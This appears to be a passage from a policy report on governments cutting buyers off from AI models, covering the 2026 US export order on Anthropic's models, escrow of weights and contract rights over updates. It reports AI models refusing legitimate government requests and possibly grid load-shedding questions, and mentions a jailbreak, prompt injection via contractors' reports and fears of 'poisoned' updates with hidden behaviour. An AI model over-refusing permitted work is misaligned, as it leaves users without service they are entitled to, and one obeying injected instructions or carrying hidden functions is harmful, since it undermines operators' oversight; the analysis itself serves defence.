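### Nineteen days in June

The clearest example of a cut-off involving AI ran from 12 June to 1 July 2026 and concerned two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

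| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence | None | None |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts named organisations | None | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | None until the next day | The same institutions |
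| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public, worldwide | US institutions, with talks continuing about foreign partners |

The first letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

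For this reason, Anthropic could not comply by blocking connections from abroad. It would have had to know every user's nationality, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check this in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) raises the further difficulty that many people reach a model indirectly, through an employer's software or an automated agent. Within hours Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

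Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the combination odd because the military intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, while the letter applied worldwide. It also doubts that someone who sends a question and receives an answer has been given the model's technology.

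These doubts did little to help customers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, 11 days after losing access, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A foreign grid operator in the same position might well have had a good case, but its engineers would have needed 1,900 hours over the 19 days the controls lasted just to make the decisions that safety requires.

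The June letters also show how differently a government can treat domestic and foreign users. The 26 June exemption covered only Mythos 5, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that it applied to American companies and agencies. Their foreign employees could also use the model, but allied governments could not.

The US lifted the curbs on condition that Anthropic look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The second ground could cover almost anything, and a foreign customer can do nothing to prevent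 its use.

### A cut-off over a safety flaw

The order followed a dispute about a safety flaw. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's filters, and the government learned of it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

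Anthropic disputed the facts and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it had exposed as minor and already known. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but through a transparent process set out in law.

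Later evidence supports Anthropic's view of how severe this jailbreak was, although most of that evidence comes from the company. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. But the government had to decide before those results were available, and the model could be dangerous if its filters failed more widely. The government's procedure is harder to defend, because its letter gave no details of the concern. The head of the export-control bureau also later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision or been required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

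Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some European lawmakers saw the June order as proof of an American kill switch. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. This is probably right, since American customers lost the models too. But a buyer is exposed whatever the motive. A grid operator could lose its model because of a dispute between two American institutions, even if neither had considered the effect on its grid.

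Anthropic resolved the matter with a safety update, a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead and the user gets a notice. The home state had used a cut-off to obtain a fix, and that fix changed the service for customers everywhere. An operator that had tested and approved Fable 5 in June would have got back a service with a filter it had never tested and occasional answers from a different model.

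No public report describes a hospital, power grid or telephone network failing because of the withdrawal. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning about hospitals, energy providers and banks, but describes no outage. The models had been on the market for only three days, so few operators of critical systems can have come to rely on them. However, Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses which had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that allied countries lost cyber capabilities.

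An operator that had frozen its system on Opus 4.8 would have noticed nothing, but one whose software automatically adopted the vendor's newest model could have lost service that evening. The same order would be much more serious if it applied to a three-year-old model that control-room staff in 20 countries had been trained to work with.

### The prosecutor's email

Sanctions can have similar effects even if the government doesn't order the vendor to switch anything off. The International Criminal Court in The Hague used Microsoft for its email. After the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who then lost access to his email account.

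Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Another executive, Hugh Milward, told a committee of the British House of Commons that the court itself had decided to turn off Khan's email. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later asked to change the record. According to Chavez, Microsoft corrected the testimony as inaccurate after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose the service entirely.

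If those reports are right, Smith's statement could still be literally true, because the court kept its service by giving up one user. A log might show the court's own administrator as the person who closed the account. An operator that keeps records of remote shutdowns should therefore also require the vendor to disclose any order or ultimatum that led to a change the operator made itself.

The pressure on the court has since grown. *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension* (Quell, 2026) reports that on 13 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign against the court that would include sanctions on organisations that work with it. In September the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported, in *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), that Microsoft had stopped working with the court because of the sanctions. In *US sanctions* (Anderson,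 2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne, interviewed about the court's need to move away from American technology, suggests that Washington may see it as "an institutional pilot".

Threatening a cut-off can be enough to do harm. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank already in trouble with its own regulator. Chavez notes that MBaer gave up its legal appeal and went into liquidation the next day, though the Treasury never finalised the measure.

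### Chinese export controls

Woodward and Rogoyski note that China also has export controls and could restrict its companies' future models. They warn that countries which treat open Chinese models as insurance against the United States are exposed if Beijing's interests change, for example after someone uses Chinese models to attack Chinese targets.

Such a restriction might cover updates to models already deployed abroad, depending on what it counted as an export. If it applied only to weights that leave China, it would not affect a model hosted there, since the vendor changes the weights at home and the foreign operator only sends questions. But the American letter of 12 June shows that a government may treat hosted access as an export too. A new version for a foreign operator's own machines would probably need a licence, even if the operator received the first version before the rules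 took effect. A new filter or a line of system instructions is harder to classify.

A government might exempt openly published models, but the exemption might not cover the fix an operator needs most urgently. An operator can download version 9 if the vendor publishes it for everyone, but a fix for a flaw in one country's grid model may be private, because publishing it would reveal the flaw to attackers. Even a short wait for a licence could last longer than the four hours the grid operator needs for its emergency tests. Before installing a Chinese model, a buyer should therefore ask the Chinese authorities for a written ruling on safety updates, or for a licence that would cover them in advance.

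### What would survive a change of mind

The table compares how several remedies would work if the vendor's home state suddenly decided to cut the buyer off.

| Remedy | The model in use | The next safety update |
|---|---|---|
| European-owned host that holds an American model's weights | Keeps running, unless the host fears sanctions | Stops |
| American promise made by the executive | Safe until a president withdraws the promise | Safe until a president withdraws the promise |
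| American promise made by statute | Safe unless an emergency exception applies or Congress repeals it | Safe only if the statute covers updates |
| Assured supply of American chips | Not covered | Not covered |
| Local deployment | Keeps running | Stops, unless somebody else can produce it |

The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four assurance levels. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require full control of the supply chain with no outside interference. Public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the package containing the Act should ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

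European ownership would help if Washington reversed its policy overnight, because Washington can't simply order a company with no American business to close an account. It is also one of the few remedies Europe can adopt without American consent. Chavez objects that a European company may still depend on American chips, models, updates and support. The June letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a European host that passed the weights to another customer could have broken American law.

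Fear of American sanctions can also cancel the protection that European ownership offers. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud and secure email services, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court in September 2026, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), a Russian report on companies worried about American sanctions. A European owner with American customers, suppliers or bank accounts may do what the US government wants without being ordered to. An assessor using the four levels should therefore ask both who owns the provider and what it would lose if the United States blacklisted it.

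Chavez would rather have the United States limit itself. Under his proposal, it could cut off an ally only on listed grounds, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users, a serious security breach or stealing weights. It would normally name the legal authority, give notice and allow time to fix the problem. A full cut-off would come only after milder steps, and systems behind essential public services would keep running even then. An order against a whole model would have to be as narrow as the concern allowed. In return, allies would have to keep their own security commitments.

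These rules would have helped in June, but less than they seem to. The government believed it faced an urgent security problem, so it would probably have used the emergency track that Chavez allows. The duty to choose the narrowest form of cut-off might have spared allied customers, if Anthropic could have told them apart from others in time. Much would depend on whether a court or another independent body could reject the emergency claim within days. The promise that essential systems will "keep running" also needs to cover safety updates, because otherwise a government could honour it while the model deteriorated.

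Chavez suggests writing the limits first into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which supports sales of American AI abroad, and later into statute. He concedes that a president could revoke the limits in those deals overnight. President Biden's order on sharing AI safety tests lasted until his successor's first day in office. A statute is much harder to undo, but Congress would have to restrict the executive for the benefit of foreigners, and a buyer signing a contract this year can't count on that.

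The closest thing to an existing guarantee is the American assurance to the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration promised continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates keep to agreed security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad". It isn't a law, and it covers chips rather than models or fixes. The order of 12 June, issued after that promise, covered foreign persons from every country, including the Emirates. If Washington changed its mind, chips already delivered would keep working unless they depended on a remote service. Breaking such a public promise would also damage Washington's reputation, but that risk protects a large customer with other suppliers to turn to better than it protects a small country that runs one control-room model.

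Woodward and Rogoyski propose combining guarantees between governments with control over the machines that run the model. They would add openly available models, shared regional capacity and basic security, since they don't expect most countries to be able to train leading models themselves. They compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo anyway because assurances are never fully credible.

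Chavez draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. In 2007 the United States committed to building future satellites without the feature that had degraded the signal, so no later president could use it on those satellites. A local copy of a model without a licence check or remote command gives a buyer the same kind of protection. Updates can't be protected this way, because the vendor's home state will always have power over a fix that nobody has written yet.

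A local copy is the buyer's first protection, and a guarantee from the home state is useful mainly for later updates. If the home state breaks the guarantee, the operator can keep running the copy while it finds a replacement. Microsoft does something similar for its own services by keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners.

Several buyers acting together could also make a guarantee harder to break. After the June cut-off, some leaders of the Group of Seven reportedly discussed a way for trusted allies to regain access. Such an arrangement would be most useful if the members agreed before the next cut-off on its terms, including a standing licence for safety updates and a notice period long enough for operators to test and install another model.

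## Keeping a version without the vendor

A local copy of the grid model protects the operator from a cut-off only if the operator has more than the file of weights. Staff must also have what they need to run the copy without help, return to it after a bad update, and recognise when it has become too old to use.

### What a frozen version includes

To freeze version 7, the operator has to keep everything that shapes its answers: the weights, system instructions, filters, tool permissions, serving software and settings, and a dated copy of the manuals the model consults. It also needs the original test results, machines that can run all of it, and a licence that outlasts the contract. A missing piece may go unnoticed for years, until a replacement chip needs a newer driver than the old serving software accepts.

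The weights need a stricter freeze than the software around them. Operating systems and serving software keep receiving security patches, often from companies other than the AI vendor. The operator can install these after checking that version 7 still passes its fixed tests. Freezing everything would leave known vulnerabilities open and make the model's behaviour only slightly more stable.

A customer using a model hosted by the vendor can get only promises about keeping a version. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, which is short for a control room that has to retrain its staff. That November, the company promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as it exists. This makes the weights less likely to be lost, but doesn't give any customer a right to run them.

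### How long a frozen version stays fit for use

Version 7's weights stay the same while the grid changes. If a new wind farm reverses the usual flow on three lines, version 7 may keep recommending actions that suited last year's grid. The operator can detect this by adding recent cases to its fixed tests every month. If the score for any safety-critical kind of advice falls below the level required at approval, the operator should stop using version 7 for that kind of advice, even if no successor is ready.

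Security sets another limit. The earlier illustrative estimate of attacks during a cut-off of D days also shows how long the operator can run a frozen version. If R is the total risk it will accept, then

0.0002 × D² / (2 × 30) = R, which gives D = √(300,000 R)

An operator that accepts a 1% risk reaches its limit after 55 days, and one that accepts 5% after 122 days. If restrictions on the model cut the danger from every flaw to a tenth, the limits become 173 and 387 days. This only roughly triples the time because flaws keep accumulating. Restrictions can therefore give the operator time to find a replacement, but they can't keep a frozen version safe indefinitely.

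The hardware that runs the model can also fail. If each of eight accelerators, the chips that run the model, has a 5% chance of failing in a year, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. A government that stops updates may also stop chip deliveries, so the operator should keep spares on site.

### When going back is more dangerous

Rollback is tempting after a bad update because staff know the old version, but it also brings back the flaws that the update fixed.

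Suppose version 7 sometimes obeyed instructions hidden in contractors' reports. Version 8 closed that hole but gives bad advice about re-energising lines. If a serious accident or a successful attack costs 50 million, the choices might compare as follows. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Choice | Daily chance of serious damage | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep version 8 with its new fault | 0.2% | 100,000 |
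| Return to version 7 while attackers are using the old hole | 5% | 2.5 million |
| Return to version 7 and disconnect outside documents | 0.1% | 50,000 |

A plain rollback would be 25 times as harmful as living with the new fault. A month earlier, when nobody was exploiting the security hole and the daily risk was perhaps 0.02%, the same rollback would have been the right choice. The operator should therefore keep an up-to-date list of each stored version's known flaws and the restrictions it needs, so that the installer can apply them in the same step. Replay protection stops an intruder from forcing a return to version 7, but the operator could still choose to return to it unwisely.

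The operator also has to restore the whole approved combination, not only the weights. Staff should discard any version 8 recommendations they haven't started carrying out, and any notes version 8 saved where version 7 would read them. If the bad advice came from a corrupted manual, a rollback won't fix it because version 7 will read the same manual.

### The Pentagon's copy of Claude

The fullest public record of what a vendor can do to a model once a customer has it comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The case shows what each side was willing to tell a court about a vendor's control. It can't show whether a copy would remain available after an export order, because the vendor and buyer are in the same country.

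The Department had used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users, since March 2025. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Department designated the company a "supply chain risk". A memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see what the Department asked the model. A deployed model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a newly trained one. Cloud companies and the Department test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

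The description of the technology came from Anthropic's head of public sector business. The government had every reason to contradict him and did not, so the evidence is fairly strong, but it covers only Anthropic. The models ran on partner companies' platforms, and whoever administers those machines could presumably stop the models. A buyer in a similar position needs the same assurance from its cloud company.

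The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates, and government lawyers later wrote of "poisoned" versions. Lin treated the shift as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

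Lin observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Updates therefore pose a real risk to buyers, whichever vendor they choose. Lin also noted that nothing in the administrative record explained why testing before deployment would be insufficient. One possible reason is that tests can miss well-hidden behaviour.

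On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 act also covers attempts to "manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took that word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no bad motive required. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

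Anthropic also told the appeals court that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the Department considered authorised, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

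The two rulings are therefore compatible on the technical point. If a buyer holds a copy, the vendor loses control of the present version but not of the next one. How much this matters depends on how long the buyer can manage without a new version. An army whose opponents have newer models may have only months. A grid operator can probably wait longer if it keeps security flaws under control, because its work changes more slowly.

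The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Since Anthropic couldn't switch off a deployed model, the more realistic danger is a refusal trained into the weights. The court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In one incident, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

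A frozen copy of a model keeps its mistaken refusals. For example, when power runs short, a control room may have to ask the model which districts to disconnect, and a general-purpose model might refuse because the request resembles sabotage. The operator should include such questions in its tests, because after a cut-off it can't ask the vendor to remove a refusal.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" covers only subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She said it should not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes, and warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, takes the opposing side in *AFPI Responds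 to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that the August decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

A buyer state writing its own law should take Henderson's warning seriously. If the state can blacklist a vendor for openly stating its limits, vendors will have a reason to hide those limits in training, where testers may not find them. The state needs the power to refuse a version whatever the vendor's motive, but that power can be separate from the power to ban the company.

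The September ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree.

The Department of War gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic argued that it was contradictory to make it keep supplying the model for up to six months while contractors could not use it, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case. If a large military thinks it needs half a year to replace a supplier it calls a threat, a grid operator should plan for its frozen version to last at least that long.

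### What to put in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits material with a third party, which releases it to the buyer under agreed conditions. An operator with a local deployment already has the weights, so escrow mainly gives it the means to repair them. For a hosted customer, the deposit may be the only copy of the weights it could ever get.

| Deposit | What the operator can't do without it |
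|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model at all |
| Serving code and build instructions | Load the weights, or patch the software that runs them |
| Filters | Screen questions and answers as in the approved version |
| System instructions | Reproduce the approved behaviour |
| Tests and the vendor's results | Check that the restored model behaves like the original |
| Retraining materials, including training code, the examples behind earlier fixes and saved intermediate copies | Correct the weights without starting again |
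| Keys | Decrypt the deposit and approve changes |

The vendor can deposit a signed change to the root keys that lets the buyer approve updates alone and is valid only on this operator's machines. Without that change, the installer would still require a vendor signature that nobody could supply. The vendor should not deposit its private signing key, because a thief could use it to sign updates for all its customers.

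The release conditions should be events that the escrow agent can confirm without deciding who is to blame. They might include the vendor's insolvency, an outage of more than 72 hours, a critical flaw left unfixed for 30 days, the end of support, or a government order to stop supplying the buyer. (The periods are illustrative.) The vendor will want a chance to object, but the operator can't wait for a lawsuit, so the agent could release what the operator needs to run the model within a day of the event and keep the retraining materials until an arbitrator has ruled. A condition that requires the vendor's consent would fail when the home state orders a cut-off, because the order would probably forbid the vendor to consent.

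Customers need separate legal advice on what happens if a software supplier goes bankrupt. American law lets customers keep many of their licensed rights, but it doesn't require the supplier to go on writing fixes.

### Splitting the key and practising the restoration

The agent can store the encrypted deposit in several places, so the custodians only need to guard a short decryption key. They can also divide the key so that none of them can use it alone. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number s, and each custodian receives one point on the line

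y = s + a x

where a is a random number that nobody keeps. If s is 7 and a is 4, the three custodians hold the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point fits lines through every possible value of s, so it doesn't reveal the key. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock.)

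The buyer's regulator, the escrow agent and a court or bank in another country might each hold one share. If the home state has authority over two of the three, it can block a release with one order. If the buyer state controls two, the vendor has no protection against an early release.

The deposit also needs regular restoration drills, because it could have gaps, as Huawei's early code deliveries to Britain did. In a drill, the agent loads the deposit onto clean, offline machines without the vendor's help. The buyer's engineers run the fixed tests and compare the results with those of the approved version, but can't take the files away. The drill should reveal any missing file, expired certificate or hidden licence check.

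A new version should not go live until its deposit has passed a drill. If the vendor releases a version every month but deposits one only once a year, the buyer could receive a model that is eleven versions old.

### The machines needed to run it

A deposit is useless if the buyer has nothing to run it on. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and the vendor stores each in one byte:

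1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 TB

A server with eight accelerators, each with 192 GB of memory, has about 1.5 TB in total. At one byte per parameter the weights take up 1 TB, which leaves about 0.5 TB for the questions, documents and calculations in progress. At two bytes per parameter they would take up 2 TB and the operator would need a second server, so the deposit has to specify the number format. The operator should test the server at storm load, since a model that fits in memory may still answer too slowly. The operator also needs another set of machines in a different building.

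Copying 1 TB takes about 2.2 hours over a 1 gigabit-per-second connection, so an operator that wants to recover within minutes has to keep the files beside the machines.

Repairing the model takes far more equipment than running it. Standard training methods use about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights, the correction to each one and a running record of past corrections. A trillion parameters would need 16 TB, which would fill 84 of these accelerators, not counting the memory for training examples. Training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged needs much less memory. A buyer with one or two servers could perhaps correct a narrow fault this way, but couldn't retrain the whole model.

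### Microsoft's deposit in Switzerland

Microsoft has the best-known arrangement of this kind among large technology companies, covering its cloud software. In April 2025 it promised to keep backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal rights to use the code. The copies are meant for use if a government orders Microsoft to suspend its European cloud services and the company fails to overturn the order in court.

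The arrangement is more credible than a deposit alone because Bleu and Delos Cloud have their own machines and staff for running Microsoft's cloud. But a court case can take months, and the company might have to obey the order in the meantime. The promise mentions code but not AI model weights. Fear of American sanctions might also stop a partner from using the code.

Commercial escrow agents offer to hold AI models, but no leading AI developer is publicly known to have deposited its weights for a foreign operator of a critical system. As a result, nobody knows how well releasing the weights to such an operator would work.

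### Theft, export law and repair

Vendors have good reason to fear theft of a model's weights, because they can't recall stolen weights and a skilled thief can train away many of the model's safeguards. As an illustration, if 20 buyer states each held a copy with a 0.5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.5% a year. A buyer state that insists on holding the weights therefore increases the risk for everyone else.

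Split keys reduce the risk of theft for a stored copy, but the operator has to decrypt the weights to run them. Some chips can keep a model encrypted everywhere outside the processor, though the operator must then make sure it can be unlocked without the vendor's server. Choosing a less valuable model would often be simpler. A smaller one trained to advise on switching would be less useful to a thief than the vendor's best general-purpose system, and it would need fewer machines. The vendor may also be more willing to deposit last year's version.

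Export law is harder to get around. American rules generally let companies store properly encrypted technology in most countries without a licence, but they treat handing over the key much like handing over the technology. A deposit in Switzerland could therefore be lawful for years but need American permission on the day of release. Moving the deposit to the buyer's country only partly helps, because the controls can also cover transfers within a foreign country. The vendor should obtain a licence that covers the release before it makes the deposit, though the American government can revoke it. An operator that already runs the model doesn't face this problem on the day of a cut-off, which is a strong reason to prefer local deployment to escrow.

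Even a successful release may leave the buyer with a model it cannot repair. The team of six to eight described earlier could test a restored model, change its instructions and add filters, but most such teams could not retrain it safely. A contract could require the vendor to train some of the buyer's engineers while relations are good, or several countries could share a repair team. Otherwise the buyer should treat the released model as a frozen version with a retirement date.

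### Openly released weights

Anyone can download an openly released model, and its publisher has no technical way to recall the copies. Some open models are already as large as the one in the hardware calculation. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

| | Vendor's model, local copy | Vendor's model, in escrow | Openly released model |
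|---|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw it | Nobody, if it has no licence check or remote command | The vendor's government, by blocking the release | Nobody, once the operator has downloaded it |
| Who can repair it | The vendor, or an operator with the materials and skills | The buyer after release, if it has the staff and machines | Anyone with the skills and machines |
| Who must repair it | The vendor, if the contract requires it | Nobody after release, in most cases | Nobody, unless the buyer hires someone |

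The buyer can't force the publisher to fix a flaw, but it can hire a domestic company to fix it or use a repair that another user has published. Attackers can also get the weights, so they can practise on their own copy for as long as they like without any vendor seeing the failed attempts. An open model in a control room therefore needs tight permissions and filters from the start.

The terms of an "open" model may also forbid an operator from using it. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama 3 models prohibits using them to operate critical infrastructure. Meta couldn't switch off a grid operator's copy, but it could sue, and a public body can hardly adopt an emergency plan that depends on breaking a licence.

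An open model can be a useful fallback without matching the vendor's model. After a cut-off, the grid operator's engineers could make the 600 daily decisions needed for safety by hand, while the open model advised on the other 9,400, where a mistake should mostly just waste fuel. The operator would still have to check that none of those 9,400 could overload a line. It can test the plan by running the open model alongside the vendor's for a few days every month, including some stormy ones.

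## Writing the agreement

An operator that can test, countersign and store its own versions still needs a rule for when the vendor wants to install an update and it wants to wait. If the contract contains only a promise to "cooperate on updates", whoever controls the machines will decide. A safer contract divides control into seven rights (to propose a change, inspect it, approve it, delay it, install it, reverse it and stop the model) and names a holder for each.

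*Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on military AI, argues that the US government should keep the authority to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and continue operating if relations with the vendor break down. A buyer also needs to be able to inspect and delay updates, because otherwise it may discover a bad one only by running it.

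### Who holds each right

The table assumes a local deployment and the signing scheme described earlier, with the regulator as one of the buyer's three keyholders. The time limits are illustrative.

| Right | Urgent security fix | Filter change | New weights | Rollback | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Vendor or operator | Vendor or operator | Vendor or operator | Vendor or operator | Vendor, operator or regulator |
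| Inspect | Operator | Operator | Operator and regulator | Operator, with the vendor's list of known flaws | Regulator, afterwards |
| Approve | Vendor and two buyer keyholders | Vendor and two buyer keyholders | Vendor and two buyer keyholders | Two buyer keyholders | Shift supervisor or regulator |
| Delay | Operator, up to 24 hours | Operator, up to 7 days | Operator, up to 60 days | Operator | Shift supervisor, to finish a switching sequence |
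| Install or carry out | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Reverse | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Shift supervisor, or the regulator if it gave the order |
| Stop the model | Shift supervisor or regulator; vendor may restrict listed functions for 72 hours | Shift supervisor or regulator | Shift supervisor or regulator | Shift supervisor or regulator | Shift supervisor or regulator |

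The operator gets 24 hours for an urgent fix because the emergency tests take about four hours, and it may also have to wake a keyholder or let a storm pass. After that, the regulator decides. The contract could instead have the fix install automatically at the deadline, as phone updates often do. That would suit a small clinic with no test team, which gains little by waiting, but on a grid the fix might install halfway through a switching sequence.

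The buyer needs to approve filter changes to prevent a repeat of the CrowdStrike outage. Wei and Shu also treat control over a model's refusals, escalation thresholds and limits on use as a separate part of sovereignty, and a vendor that can edit filters without approval has that control. But seven days is too long to wait if the vendor changes its filters every day. In that case, the parties could list the filters that only screen incoming documents and let the vendor change those immediately, while the operator keeps the right to reverse the changes.

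Sixty days for new weights is enough time for the ten-day test, one rejected attempt and a suitable maintenance window. The operator may still refuse the new weights after that, but it must write down what it will do instead, and the vendor may charge for supporting the old version. A contract with no deadline would protect the buyer better, but the vendor would have to maintain every version that any customer wanted to keep, and many vendors would refuse to sign.

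The buyer can order a rollback alone, as in the signing scheme. A buyer with weak security staff might reasonably let the vendor veto rollbacks to versions with a flaw that attackers are using, though the vendor's home state could then block a rollback through the vendor. The right to shut down the model belongs to the shift supervisor, and also to the regulator because the operator may be reluctant to lose the savings. A vendor could share this right once the operator has shown, in a drill under storm conditions, that it can cope with losing the model without warning.

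If the vendor hosts the AI, the contract should define the buyer's rights to approve, delay and reverse updates as periods during which the vendor must keep both the old and new versions running. The vendor should pay for each day it falls short.

### What European law already assigns

Two EU laws assign some of these rights, but most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. They must also tell affected users. These duties extend to products already on the market. The Act's other duties for manufacturers begin on 11 December 2027.

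From then on, products must install security updates automatically by default where appropriate, and users must be able to opt out or postpone. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude products for professional networks from this requirement, especially critical and industrial networks where an automatic update could disrupt operations. So a grid operator keeps its right to postpone updates. The manufacturer must still release fixes without delay and, where technically feasible, separately from new functions. The Act sets no deadline for the operator to install them.

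The Act helps less with old versions. Manufacturers must normally support a product for at least five years, but they are allowed to fix only the latest version if customers can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for adjustments to their hardware or software. The Act doesn't mention the cost of retesting a model or retraining a control room. A purely hosted model may also fall outside the Act, which covers remote computing mainly where a product depends on it.

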